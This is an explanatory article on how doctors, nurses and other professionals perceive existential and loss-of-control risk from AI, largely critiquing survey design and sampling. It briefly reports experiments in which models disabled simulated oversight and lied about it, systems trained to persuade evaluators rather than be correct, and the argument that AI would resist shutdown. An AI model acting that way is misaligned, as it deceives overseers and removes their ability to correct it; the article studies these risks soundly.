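# What doctors and other professionals think about long-term and existential risks from advanced AI

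## What existential risk from AI means, and how surveys ask about it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that very capable AI systems could cause human extinction or an equally severe and permanent loss of humanity's future. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing, raised versions of this worry before the technology existed. Since about 2018, researchers have surveyed hospital staff, doctors, AI researchers, forecasters, executives and public officials about the risk. The answers seem to conflict, in good part because the surveys define the danger differently, ask about it in different forms and reach different people.

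### The terms

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which applied the term to any risk whose bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom excluded a world war fought with conventional weapons, because humanity could eventually recover. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) also uses the broader term "global catastrophic risk" for events that seriously damage human well-being worldwide, only some of which would end in extinction. Someone who expects AI to help cause a pandemic with millions of deaths can therefore answer yes to a survey question about catastrophe and no to one about extinction.

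Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, puts the threshold at "all or almost all cognitive tasks". Surveys often define AGI differently or don't define it at all. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) told his 111 respondents that AGI meant AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, regardless of its other abilities. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

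Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals that differ from what its makers or users intended. Here, "goal" means the outcome that a system's behaviour tends towards, whether or not the system is conscious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways this can happen. First, developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made a system better at convincing them that its answers were correct, without making the answers more correct. Second, the system may learn the wrong lesson from good training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

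Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, and passive loss of control, in which people give it up. The argument below concerns active loss of control. An example of the passive kind is a doctor's fear that hospitals will come to depend on software nobody dares to overrule.

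### The standard argument, and the route through misuse

The usual case for taking the risk seriously has four steps.

1. **AI systems become more capable than people.** Several companies are trying to build AGI. Some proponents add that AGI would quickly improve itself into superintelligence. Armitage (2025), in *Artificial general intelligence*, an opinion piece by a British general practitioner, takes this view. The argument doesn't strictly need the rapid jump, only systems that can eventually out-plan the people overseeing them.

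2. **Their goals are not exactly those intended.** The coin experiment is a harmless miniature of the problem. Greater intelligence would not repair the fault by itself, if Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, is right that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He named this the orthogonality thesis.

3. **Most goals are served by gaining resources and avoiding shutdown.** This is instrumental convergence, the second thesis of Bostrom's 2012 paper: sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. Consider one system built to prove theorems and another built to design drugs. Both would get further with more computing power, and both would fail if somebody switched them off. Neither needs a survival instinct or any hostility to people for this to hold.

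4. **People lose control.** A system that can out-plan its overseers, and whose goal is better served if they cannot correct it, may prevent them from doing so. Extinction could then follow from indifference. In an example from Bostrom's 2002 paper, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

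Experts dispute every step. The third has had some formal scrutiny. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to study what an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose, and found biases towards leaving less to chance and towards preserving its own desires. This supports part of the thesis, but such biases are much weaker than a prediction that the agent will seize resources.

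Laboratory evidence is also suggestive but limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that disabled simulated oversight mechanisms, then made false statements about what they had done, after researchers told them to reach a goal "at all costs". Because the instruction all but invited this behaviour, the experiment is stronger evidence that models can act this way than that they would do so unprompted. According to the report, a real loss of control would require sufficient capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. People who doubt any one of these can reject the conclusion. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) finds only "weak plausibility" for such scenarios but still recommends that institutions keep monitoring the capabilities that would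 enable them.

Because the steps form a chain, moderate differences about each one produce large differences in the final estimate. Suppose a doctor gives step 1 an 80% chance, step 2 a 50% chance if step 1 happens, step 3 a 50% chance if the first two happen, and a 25% chance that all three would end in lost control and extinction. Multiplying these gives 5%. A colleague who gives each of the four a 90% chance gets about 66%, although both doctors agree that every step is possible and that the first is likely.

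Misuse is a separate route, in which a person, group or state deliberately uses AI to do enormous harm and the AI does what its user wants. Armitage gives examples close to medicine: attacks that alter electronic health records or disrupt patient monitoring, false health information on a scale that undermines vaccination, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Most of these would be catastrophes short of extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins regard loss of control over AGI as the AI scenario most directly linked to extinction, and the estimates they collect for engineered pathogens differ widely. Millett and Snyder-Beattie thought it extremely unlikely that a biological weapon would by itself kill everyone, while the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk as high as 1 in 30 over the coming century. Misuse matters for interpreting surveys because a respondent can rate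 AI an existential danger purely out of fear of bioterrorism, without believing that an AI would ever resist being turned off.

### The 2023 Statement on AI Risk

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which contributed to a debate that several surveys respond to. The statement declares that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to its preamble, people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short text would show how many experts shared that concern.

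Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. So did the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists philosophers, lawyers, economists, climate scientists and people who study pandemics and nuclear weapons. It does not list practising doctors as a group, and it notes that no leaders from Meta had signed. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said in the release that AI already posed immediate risks, including malicious use and misinformation.

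The sentence gives no probability, date or mechanism, so people who put the chance of extinction at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it. Prominent researchers are far apart on the probability. According to Field, Roman Yampolskiy estimates a 99% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, while Yann LeCun believes the probability is effectively zero. A list of signatures also can't show how common the view is in any profession, because nobody counted the people who saw the text and declined to sign.

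### Three ways to ask

Surveys about AI risk measure different things depending on the type of question. In an agreement question, respondents say how far they agree with a statement. In a probability question, they estimate the percentage chance of an outcome. In a priority question, they choose the risk that worries them most from a list or name it in their own words.

A hypothetical hospital consultant answers three surveys about AI. In the first, she puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction this century at 5%. In the second, she ticks "somewhat agree" for the statement "AI is dangerous". In the third, asked for her greatest worry about AI, she writes "disinformation".

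These answers are consistent. She thinks extinction is unlikely, but a 1 in 20 chance is high for an outcome that severe, and she also has smaller dangers in mind, so she partly agrees that AI is dangerous. She ranks disinformation first because she is nearly certain of it and already has to deal with it when her patients bring it to the clinic. A question about her top priority doesn't show whether she ranks extinction second or twentieth.

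If a pollster surveyed 1,000 people exactly like her and merged "somewhat agree" with "strongly agree", 100% would say that AI is dangerous. The share who put the chance of extinction at 10% or more would be 0%, as would the share who name extinction as their main worry. A reader who saw these figures in three newspapers would assume that the surveys had reached three different groups.

The same effect appears in real data. Field asked his AI experts to rate nine statements on a five-point scale. Before they read any of the safety material he gave them, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. These figures add up to 120%, so if everybody answered both questions, at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both statements. Someone can consistently think a risk is exaggerated and still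 want the relevant engineers to worry about it. Quoting only one of the figures, however, could make the same group sound alarmed or dismissive.

Probability questions are more exact, but people mistake the share of respondents who gave a probability for the probability itself. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a survey of 2,778 AI authors in which between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or an equally bad outcome. This does not mean that researchers put the chance of extinction at 40 or 50%. The share varied by almost fourteen percentage points depending on how the question was framed.

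### Who answers, and what a margin of error leaves out

The response rate is the share of invited people who reply. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, a rate of about 10%. Even with a low rate, a small sample gives a rough but fair picture if the people who reply resemble those who don't. If the two groups differ, the results have self-selection bias. An invitation to a survey about AI catastrophe may appeal most to people who already worry about it, or to people who are tired of hearing about it, and it is impossible to tell which from the replies alone.

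The margin of error measures how far a result is likely to differ by chance from the true figure when a pollster draws a sample at random. For a share p among n respondents, the usual 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With Field's 111 respondents and a share of 77%, it is roughly 8 percentage points either way. With 2,778 respondents and a share near one half, it is about 2 points. The formula uses only the number of respondents and the share who gave a particular answer, so it doesn't account for people who didn't respond.

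A survey can overstate concern about existential risk if worried doctors are more likely to reply. Suppose a pollster writes to 1,000 doctors, of whom 300 are worried and 700 are not, and 60 of the worried doctors reply (one in five) and 35 of the others (one in twenty). Of the 95 replies, 63% express worry, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The pollster therefore reports a range of 53 to 73%, although only 30% of the 1,000 doctors are worried.

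A larger survey would be just as wrong but look more trustworthy. If the pollster had emailed 100,000 doctors who replied at the same rates, 9,500 would have replied and the result would still be 63%, but the margin of error would have shrunk to about 1 point. Pollsters can weight their results by age, sex or specialty, but this helps only to the extent that those traits explain who replied. They can't weight by worry about AI, because they don't know how common it is among the doctors who didn't reply.

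A survey's results depend on who is invited as well as who replies. Field sent most of his invitations to authors from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, but he also invited doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn connections and AI safety researchers from a fellowship programme. The safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, and they disagreed strongly with the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated (an average of 1.57 on the five-point scale, against 3.27 for academics). Including more of them would have changed the overall result even if everyone's opinions had stayed the same.

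The largest surveys in this field are of AI researchers. Smaller or more specialised studies cover forecasters, experts on other catastrophic risks such as nuclear war and pandemics, executives, public officials and professional risk managers. Few surveys have asked clinicians about existential risk, and those few are small. Armitage wrote in 2025 that health professionals had paid almost no attention to the threat from AGI. That is one doctor's impression, and neither silence nor a scarcity of surveys shows what most doctors believe. Their beliefs about existential risk also can't be inferred from their views on diagnostic software or patient privacy, or from the views of computer scientists.

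## Hospital staff asked whether AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons

Castagno and Khalifa (2020) ran one of the few surveys of hospital staff to include a question close to existential risk from AI, at the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust. For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence Among Healthcare Staff*, they placed a link to a short online questionnaire in the trust's e-newsletter, which went to all 7,538 employees. Ninety-eight people (1.3%) filled it in. The newsletter carried the link only once because the COVID-19 pandemic broke out soon afterwards.

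Most of the eight questions dealt with everyday matters such as speech-recognition software and privacy. In the sixth, respondents agreed or disagreed, completely or partially, with the statement "AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons", which Castagno and Khalifa took from a 2018 talk by the entrepreneur Elon Musk at a festival in Texas. Overall, 40% agreed at least partially, but the share varied widely by profession.

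| Group | Respondents | Agreed at least partially | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 34 | 7 | 21% |
| "Other" staff | 23 | about 13 | 56% |
| Nurses, therapists and managers | 41 | about 19 | 46% |
| Everyone | 98 | 39 | 40% |

Castagno and Khalifa give percentages for doctors, "other" staff and the whole sample. The head counts are calculated from those percentages, and the row for nurses, therapists and managers is calculated by subtracting doctors and "other" staff from the whole sample.

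The "other" group made up 23 of the 64 respondents who weren't doctors. It consisted of eight physician associates, six clinical researchers, two pharmacists, two patient flow coordinators and five people with jobs ranging from lawyer to childcare worker. Among all 64, about half agreed with the statement.

Of the same 98 people, 77 (79%) thought AI could be useful or extremely useful in their own area, although 78 (80%) thought it might bring serious privacy problems. If everybody answered every question, at least 18 of the 39 people (46%) who agreed with Musk that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons also thought it could be useful in their area.

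Only 10% were worried that AI would replace them at work, and 72% had no worry at all, according to Castagno and Khalifa. The remaining 18% were presumably "mildly worried". The 10% isn't comparable with the 40% for nuclear weapons, which includes every degree of agreement. Including every degree of worry would raise the replacement figure to 28%.

### How much 98 replies can support

Seven of the 34 doctors agreed, but a sample this small is weak evidence about doctors in general. One more doctor ticking "partially agree" would have raised the result from 21% to 24%. Even if the 34 were a random sample of the trust's doctors, a 95% interval for the share who agree would run from about 10% to 37%, using Wilson's method, which suits small samples better than the usual formula.

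For the survey as a whole, Castagno and Khalifa give a margin of error of 9.64%. This appears to be the standard formula for a share of 40% among 98 people, with a slight reduction because the trust has a finite number of staff:

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 98) × √((7,538 − 98) / (7,538 − 1)) ≈ 0.0964

That is the margin for a random sample, but these 98 people selected themselves, by reading a newsletter, following a link and pressing "submit".

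If 2% of the staff who agreed with the statement replied, and 1% of those who disagreed, the 40% agreement in the sample would correspond to 25% across the trust. If the rates were reversed, it would correspond to 57%. Nobody knows the real rates. Castagno and Khalifa suspect that people interested in AI were more likely to reply and viewed it more positively than their colleagues, in which case 40% may be too low. But people alarmed by AI also had a reason to reply. Without assumptions about the 7,440 people who didn't reply, the survey shows only that between 0.5% and 99.2% of the trust's staff would have agreed.

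### What the statement leaves open

Even with a perfect sample, the answers would have been hard to interpret, because "more dangerous" could mean that AI is more likely to cause harm, that the harm would be worse, or that AI will do more damage in total. The question also compares weapons built for destruction, which a few states keep under guard, with a general technology that people use for thousands of purposes.

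Suppose a cardiologist puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% and from nuclear war at 8%, so she disagrees that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. A surgeon at the same hospital agrees with the statement. He thinks AI could never threaten humanity's survival, but he doubts that anyone will use nuclear weapons again and expects faulty AI software to injure many patients. The surgeon's answer suggests more concern about AI, although only the cardiologist thinks it poses an existential risk.

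The statement is also in the present tense and has no time frame. A respondent who thought that AI was harmless in 2020 but might be catastrophic by 2060 had to guess which period to consider. In their abstract, Castagno and Khalifa write that 40% considered AI "potentially even more dangerous" than nuclear weapons, but the statement that people rated did not include the word "potentially".

Merging full and partial agreement is another problem. AI either is more dangerous than nuclear weapons or it isn't, so "partially agree" might mean "in some respects", "probably" or "I'm not sure". Respondents had no neutral option and no way to say that they didn't know. Many had little basis for an answer, since 64% had never knowingly encountered AI at work and 87% were unaware of how deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks, differs from the rest of the field. Someone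 without an opinion had to agree or disagree, and the two "partial" answers were the mildest available.

Interviews may help explain such answers. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, 13 of 20 professionals described AI as strange or unnerving, but they typically described worries they expected other people to have, and said these felt more like science fiction or conspiracy theory. One GP thought that an AI able to do everything was possible in theory and "very, very scary", then said it was probably science fiction. His view would fit either of the two middle answers in the Royal Free survey.

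Agreement with the statement doesn't show that a respondent believes AI might cause human extinction. The questionnaire doesn't mention extinction. We can infer even less from disagreement, since a person can believe AI is an existential risk and still think nuclear weapons are a bigger one.

### Why doctors agreed less often than others

Chance could explain the gap between doctors and "other" staff, though it isn't the most likely explanation. Castagno and Khalifa used a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the answers and checks whether some groups rank higher than others by more than chance would usually produce. Across the five professional categories, the p-value was 0.007, meaning that if the professions held the same views, differences at least this large would occur about 7 times in 1,000. In pairwise comparisons, only doctors and "other" staff differed significantly (p = 0.03 after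 correcting for the number of pairs).

However, they ran the Kruskal-Wallis test on seven questions, which gave them seven chances to get a low p-value by luck. A strict correction multiplies 0.007 by seven, giving about 0.05, the conventional threshold for significance. None of these tests can detect self-selection. If worried pharmacists clicked on the link and worried doctors were too busy, the p-value would be just as low.

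The survey provides no evidence that doctors feared AI less because they knew more about it. The professions did not differ detectably in how many applications of AI they had come across (p = 0.91) or in whether they understood the two technical terms (p = 0.58). They also did not differ detectably in their answers about being replaced (p = 0.82), so the survey does not support fear for one's job as an explanation either. With groups of between 7 and 34 people, the survey could easily have missed real differences, so these results weaken both explanations without ruling them out. A difference in age or sex between the groups might also be responsible, but Castagno and Khalifa recorded neither.

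Some evidence from elsewhere suggests that doctors are more comfortable with AI in general. Uygun İlikhan, Ülke and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic and ambivalent attitudes toward clinical artificial intelligence*, surveyed 127 physicians, 129 nurses and four technicians face to face at a public hospital in Ankara. Physicians reported greater readiness to work with AI, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and self-rated knowledge. This fits the London pattern only loosely, because the Ankara questions were about clinical tools and the significant gap in London was between doctors and a miscellaneous group that contained no nurses.

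### A scale with an item on control

Several later studies of health workers use the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale, a questionnaire that Schepman and Rodway developed for the general public. People rate 20 statements, 12 favourable to AI and eight unfavourable, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The unfavourable ones include "I think Artificial Intelligence is dangerous" and "Artificial Intelligence might take control of people". The second comes closer to loss of control than anything in the Royal Free survey.

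*AI literacy as a potential mediator between attitude and self-efficacy* (Liu, Zhao and Zeng, 2026) gives the average score on every item for 221 nurses from ten paediatric intensive care units in Sichuan, China, who took part between May and July 2025. The average was 3.28 for AI taking control of people and 3.27 for AI being dangerous.

The nurses almost certainly lean towards disagreement, even though both figures are a little above the neutral 3. Researchers who use this scale reverse the scores on the unfavourable items, so that a high score always means a favourable attitude to AI. *Mechanisms of nurses' AI use intention formation in Sichuan, Yunnan, and Beijing* states that 5 means strong disagreement on these eight items. Liu and colleagues say they reversed the scores too, and their figures support this. The 20 printed averages add up to 71.02, the total they report. If the printed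 figures were raw answers, the total after reversal would be 66.42. Liu and colleagues also cite the item on AI making many errors as a sign of concern, which fits reversed scoring because that item has the lowest printed average of the eight, at 3.09.

When the scores are reversed so that higher numbers mean more agreement, the nurses' averages are 2.72 for AI taking control of people and 2.73 for AI being dangerous, both slightly on the disagreeing side of neutral. The standard deviation for the control item was 1.11, so if the answers roughly followed a bell curve, about a quarter of the nurses still agreed that AI might take control of people. This is a rough estimate, and the nurses were a convenience sample from one province.

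It is also unclear what kind of control they meant. *Nurses' perceptions, experience and knowledge regarding artificial intelligence*, a survey in Germany, found that nurses' concerns included losing control over AI and the helplessness this can cause, as well as malfunctions, impersonal care and maintenance costs. Nurses could report a fear of losing control whether they imagined software overriding their judgement on the ward or a superintelligence that nobody can switch off.

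### What a total score hides

When a paper reports only the scale's total, which can range from 20 to 100, readers can't recover even this much. Two nurses could both score 72 with different views of AI's dangers. The first agrees with all twelve favourable items and is neutral on all eight unfavourable ones. The second strongly agrees with four favourable items, agrees with the other eight, and is neutral on six of the unfavourable ones, but she strongly agrees that AI is dangerous and that it might take control of people. Those last two answers can move the total by at most 8 points on a scale that spans 80, so slightly more favourable answers to other items can offset them.

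*Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* notes that the scale's developers advise against computing a single total. *Determinants of medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence* follows this advice and scores the favourable and unfavourable items separately, so enthusiasm and worry don't cancel out. But the unfavourable score still combines danger and control with spying, errors and unethical use by organisations, so a medical student who is very worried about surveillance could get the same score as one who fears for humanity.

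The scale can also be misread in a much larger Chinese study, *AI literacy and attitudes among maternal and child health nurses* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,031 people, including 498 experienced nurses who supervise trainees and 533 interns. The study found that "AI fear" was the most central and influential element in the nurses' thinking. Centrality measures how closely the answers to one item track the answers to the others, not how many nurses were afraid. An item can be highly central even if nearly everyone disagrees with it, as long as the few who agree also differ from their colleagues on other items.

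The two most central items in that study were about dread of the technology and anxiety about its future uses. In the smaller sample that Liu and colleagues surveyed, nurses agreed with the corresponding items ("I find Artificial Intelligence sinister" and the one about shivering with discomfort at future uses) less than with any other unfavourable items. The same items can therefore be central in one group and unpopular in another, but because the samples differ, this doesn't show how common fear was among the 1,031.

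### Fear among doctors and students

Most doctors and students who were asked whether they are afraid of AI, without a comparison to nuclear weapons, said they were not. In *Attitude and perception toward artificial intelligence among German physicians*, Giebel, Raszke and colleagues (2026) used a different general scale, which includes the item "I am afraid of AI". Among 445 physicians with intensive care experience, 71.2% disagreed, and the average score was 1.99 out of 5. The response rate was 8.3%. The sample was 82% male, and 92% held senior posts, so the results are weak evidence about junior doctors.

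Medical and dental students were even less afraid. Fitzek and Choi (2024, *Shaping future practices*) received 409 valid replies from German-speaking students in Germany, Austria and Switzerland between April and July 2023. Fear of AI developments averaged 1.76 on a scale up to 5, and at least half the students gave 1, the lowest answer anyone chose. About a quarter gave 3 or more, so a minority did have real misgivings. The students were also very excited about AI, with an average of 4.64.

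The fear item read "These developments scare me", and Fitzek and Choi list it after statements that AI will revolutionise medicine and that all doctors will be replaced in the foreseeable future. A student would naturally take "these developments" to mean changes in the profession. The Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction halfway through the fieldwork, but nothing in the item would have reminded students of it. Fitzek and Choi also recruited through adverts on Facebook and Instagram, which they acknowledge may have attracted students who were unusually comfortable with technology.

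*Community Health Nurses' Knowledge and Perceptions of AI in Canada* found that 80 of 202 nurses (39.6%) felt uncomfortable with developments in AI. This is close to the Royal Free's 40%, but discomfort is a far weaker reaction than considering AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and it needn't involve any thought of catastrophe. Unfamiliarity alone could make someone uneasy, and more than half of the nurses rated their own understanding of AI technologies as fair or non-existent.

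## What surveys of doctors ask about, from patient safety to replacement

The Royal Free survey was unusual in asking hospital staff about a danger outside the hospital. Researchers who survey doctors about AI usually ask how they use it at work and what might go wrong there, such as misdiagnosis, lawsuits, leaked records and job losses. None of the six surveys compared below includes loss of control of AI or human extinction among its concerns, so they can't show how many doctors fear either.

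In early 2026, 81% of physicians surveyed by the American Medical Association (AMA) used AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023 (AMA, 2026). The publisher Elsevier surveyed 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries between December 2025 and February 2026. According to Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance*, 49% used AI at work but only 37% considered AI tools trustworthy. Trust was lower in the United States (19%) and the United Kingdom (21%).

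### The concerns doctors report

When surveys offer errors as an option, they come at or near the top of doctors' concerns. In June 2025 the Royal College of Physicians (RCP) emailed a survey to 18,808 members and fellows in the UK, and 541 answered the question about concerns. Error came first with 73%, followed by liability (54%) and the de-skilling of clinicians (52%). The RCP describes error as the "biggest concern" of the 73%, but the shares for all the options add up to about 400%, so respondents must have ticked about four concerns each on average. The 73% therefore includes everyone who ticked error, whether or not it was their biggest concern.

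For *How do GPs Want Large Language Models to be Applied*, Armitage (2025) recruited 107 British GPs through two Facebook groups in November 2024 and asked them to imagine a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, inside their clinical software. When they could select any number of concerns, the most common were liability (89%), accuracy (87%) and patient safety (79%). When they had to choose one, the most common was patient safety (36.2%).

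American doctors also worry most about errors. For *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice*, Ratnaparkhi, Moore and colleagues surveyed 941 physicians at US academic institutions in 2023. Of these, 79% were concerned about clinical errors and 62% about AI reproducing human biases. In *Portraying Ethical Risks of Medical AI*, 52% of about 600 physicians agreed that "AI treatment errors endanger lives", a statement about the lives of individual patients.

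Privacy and legal responsibility are the other common worries. *Healthcare ethics and artificial intelligence* (Warrington and Holm, 2024) reports 211 eligible replies from UK doctors reached through social media and medical institutions. The doctors rated eleven statements of concern. 87% agreed with the most widely shared one, about commercial companies using patient data, and 74% were concerned about their own legal responsibility if they used AI for diagnosis or treatment planning. Healthcare Management's *Over quarter of GPs use AI* reports a survey in which 84% of GPs were concerned about a lack of regulatory oversight. GPs who didn't use AI were consistently the most worried about safety, liability and privacy.

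The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 88% of physicians were at least "mildly" concerned about loss of skills. According to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA* (2026), 70% worried about current medical students and residents, who are doctors in specialist training, but only 28%, or 35% of those early in their careers, worried about their own skills.

Skill loss partly resembles passive loss of control, in which people give up control. A radiologist who has let software read every scan for ten years may no longer notice its mistakes, and a hospital full of such radiologists couldn't easily switch the software off. But the hospital could retrain its staff or hire others, so a doctor can worry about skill loss without thinking that humanity is in danger.

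*Seven deadly sins in artificial intelligence for digital medicine* (Müller, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey that comes closest to the ideas behind existential risk. Between July 2024 and March 2025, people in 143 countries rated seven statements about how medical AI can fail. The final analysis covered 914 respondents (the paper elsewhere gives 915), of whom only 36% worked in medicine. The statement with the most support was that relying on AI without enough validation can cause harm. Of all respondents, 69% fully agreed that AI systems optimise for measures that don't match meaningful human outcomes, as did 81% of those in medicine.

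That second statement describes misalignment on a small scale. For example, if developers reward a hospital's AI system for shortening patients' stays, it might learn to recommend discharging people too early. Someone who agrees that this can happen has accepted a modest version of the second step in the standard argument, that an AI system's goals may differ from those its makers intended. The statement doesn't cover whether a system might resist correction, and Müller and colleagues propose optimising for several objectives at once as the remedy. The high agreement is also poor evidence that respondents would have raised the problem themselves, because they were rating statements the researchers had written in advance. A few complained that the wording was leading.

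| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | Leading concerns | Loss of control or extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMA | January to February 2026 | 1,692 US physicians | Skill loss (88% at least mildly concerned); privacy (41% expected AI to do harm, 13% to help) | Not among the main findings |
| RCP | June 2025 | 541 UK physicians | Error (73%); liability (54%); de-skilling (52%) | No item |
| Warrington and Holm | January to March 2024 | 211 UK doctors | Companies using patient data (87%); legal and ethical implications (74%); legal responsibility (74%) | No item |
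| Armitage | November 2024 | 107 UK GPs | Liability (89%); accuracy (87%); patient safety (79%, and the top single concern at 36.2%) | No item |
| Müller and colleagues | July 2024 to March 2025 | 915 people, 36% of them in medicine | Blind trust (85% fully agreed); AI that monitors itself (76%); misleading forecasts (73%) | No item; the nearest is about wrong targets in optimisation |
| Ratnaparkhi and colleagues | January to November 2023 | 941 US academic physicians | Clinical errors (79%); bias (62%) | Not among the leading concerns |

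"No item" in the table means that the complete list of concerns or statements contains nothing on either subject.

### What a missing question can show

A topic's absence from a survey shows what the researchers wanted to know, but it is almost no evidence about what the respondents believe. Warrington and Holm's eleven statements don't mention clinical error or patient safety, for instance, but nobody would conclude that their 211 doctors didn't mind if AI misdiagnosed patients. The statements don't mention extinction either, and that is no better evidence that the doctors don't believe in the risk.

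Doctors also have little reason to raise extinction themselves when asked about AI in the clinic. Imagine a radiotherapist who thinks there is a 10% chance of nuclear war in her lifetime. If a researcher asked about her concerns over a new treatment machine, she would mention dose errors and breakdowns rather than nuclear war, even though radiotherapy and nuclear weapons both depend on nuclear physics.

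The option "other" doesn't solve this problem. In the RCP's survey 42 people (8%) chose it, and in Armitage's survey eight people did. The RCP asked about concerns with "using AI in clinical practice", so even if all 42 meant extinction, the result would only show how many physicians considered it a concern of that kind. A physician could think extinction quite likely and still consider it the wrong answer to that question.

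Armitage's questionnaire shows that a survey can omit extinction and loss of control even when the researcher takes such risks seriously. He has argued in print that AGI threatens humanity's survival, and in *Physicians for AI Safety* (Armitage, 2026), he and two other physicians called on the profession to act.

An open question lets doctors raise concerns of their own. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care*, by Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, surveyed 1,005 UK GPs in January 2025 about generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The survey ended by inviting "any comments about the topic or the survey", and 611 GPs responded, writing about 13 words each on average. The published comments are mostly about training, paperwork, privacy, empathy and jobs. One GP, who had not used generative AI in his practice, called AI a Pandora's box that was already open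 and wrote that people lacked the safeguards to control its "potentially catastrophic" effects.

He didn't name the catastrophe, but he may have been thinking of something like loss of control. His comment shows that a GP may raise such a worry without being asked, but the comments can't show how common it is. The GPs had just answered questions about their own practices and were asked for one or two brief comments, so most of those who also worried about humanity's future would probably have written about something closer to their work.

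Some researchers ask doctors about AI outside medicine. As part of a general attitude scale, Giebel and colleagues asked German physicians how much they agreed with the statement "AI will make this world a better place". The average score was 3.27 out of 5, slightly above neutral. This is little evidence of what they think about existential risk, because a physician who expects AI to cure many diseases could agree with the statement and still put the chance of extinction at 5%.

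### Doctors' fears for their own profession

When researchers describe doctors' fears about AI as "existential", they may mean the fear of losing a job rather than the fear of human extinction. In the interview study *General Practitioners' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems*, nine of 18 GPs expressed "existential anxiety", which the study defines to include fears of no longer being useful and of losing doctors' unique status. Blease and colleagues similarly write of an "existential threat" to GPs' profession.

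The share of doctors who fear or expect replacement varies greatly with the wording of the question. In the RCP's survey, 7% ticked the concern that "my job will cease to exist". In Warrington and Holm's survey, 40% were concerned that AI would over time replace doctors "in some areas", which is a much weaker claim because AI could take over reading routine scans without putting any GP out of work. Doctors in training were more concerned about this partial replacement than those who had finished, and doctors who rated their knowledge of AI more highly were less concerned.

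*Medical clinical minds meet artificial intelligence*, a survey of Italian physicians, used different wording again. In it, 56.4% disagreed that AI was a threat to their professional role and 31.5% were neutral, which leaves about 12% who agreed.

In a 2025 survey of 5,000 doctors in China, 40% believed that AI would replace their current work, according to City News Service's *Rx for Medical AI*. This is the highest figure for doctors who outright expect replacement. But 79% said that AI would improve healthcare without diminishing the professional value of physicians, so if everybody answered both questions, at least 19% held both views. These doctors may have expected AI to take over their current tasks and leave them with others.

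### What GPs expected in 2018

The most detailed survey on replacement predates chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Computerization and the future of primary care*, Blease, Bernstein and colleagues (2018) surveyed 720 UK GPs about six parts of their job. They invited 1,474 GPs at random from a large online network for doctors, and 49% replied, compared with the RCP's 3%.

For each task, the GPs judged how likely it was that future technology would be able to "fully replace and not merely aid" human doctors, and do the work at least as well as the average GP. Those who answered "likely" or "extremely likely" then estimated when this would happen.

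| Task | Thought full replacement likely | Of those, expected it within ten years | Share of all 720 who expected it within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 80% | 79% | 64% |
| Prognosis | 53% | 49% | 26% |
| Personalised treatment plans | 39% | 57% | 22% |
| Referral to other professionals | 38% | 58% | 22% |
| Diagnosis | 32% | 35% | 11% |
| Empathic care | 6% | 28% | 2% |

The last column is calculated from the number of GPs who gave each answer. Only about one GP in nine thought that technology would be able to take over diagnosis within ten years of the survey, by June 2028. Of the GPs who thought it would happen eventually, most expected it to take longer, with 44% saying 11 to 25 years and 21% saying more than 25.

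The GPs were most doubtful about empathy. For empathic care, 69% chose "extremely unlikely" and another 25% chose "unlikely", while 24% chose "extremely unlikely" for diagnosis. Only 40 of the 720 thought a machine would ever match the average GP at empathic care, too few for their estimated dates to mean much.

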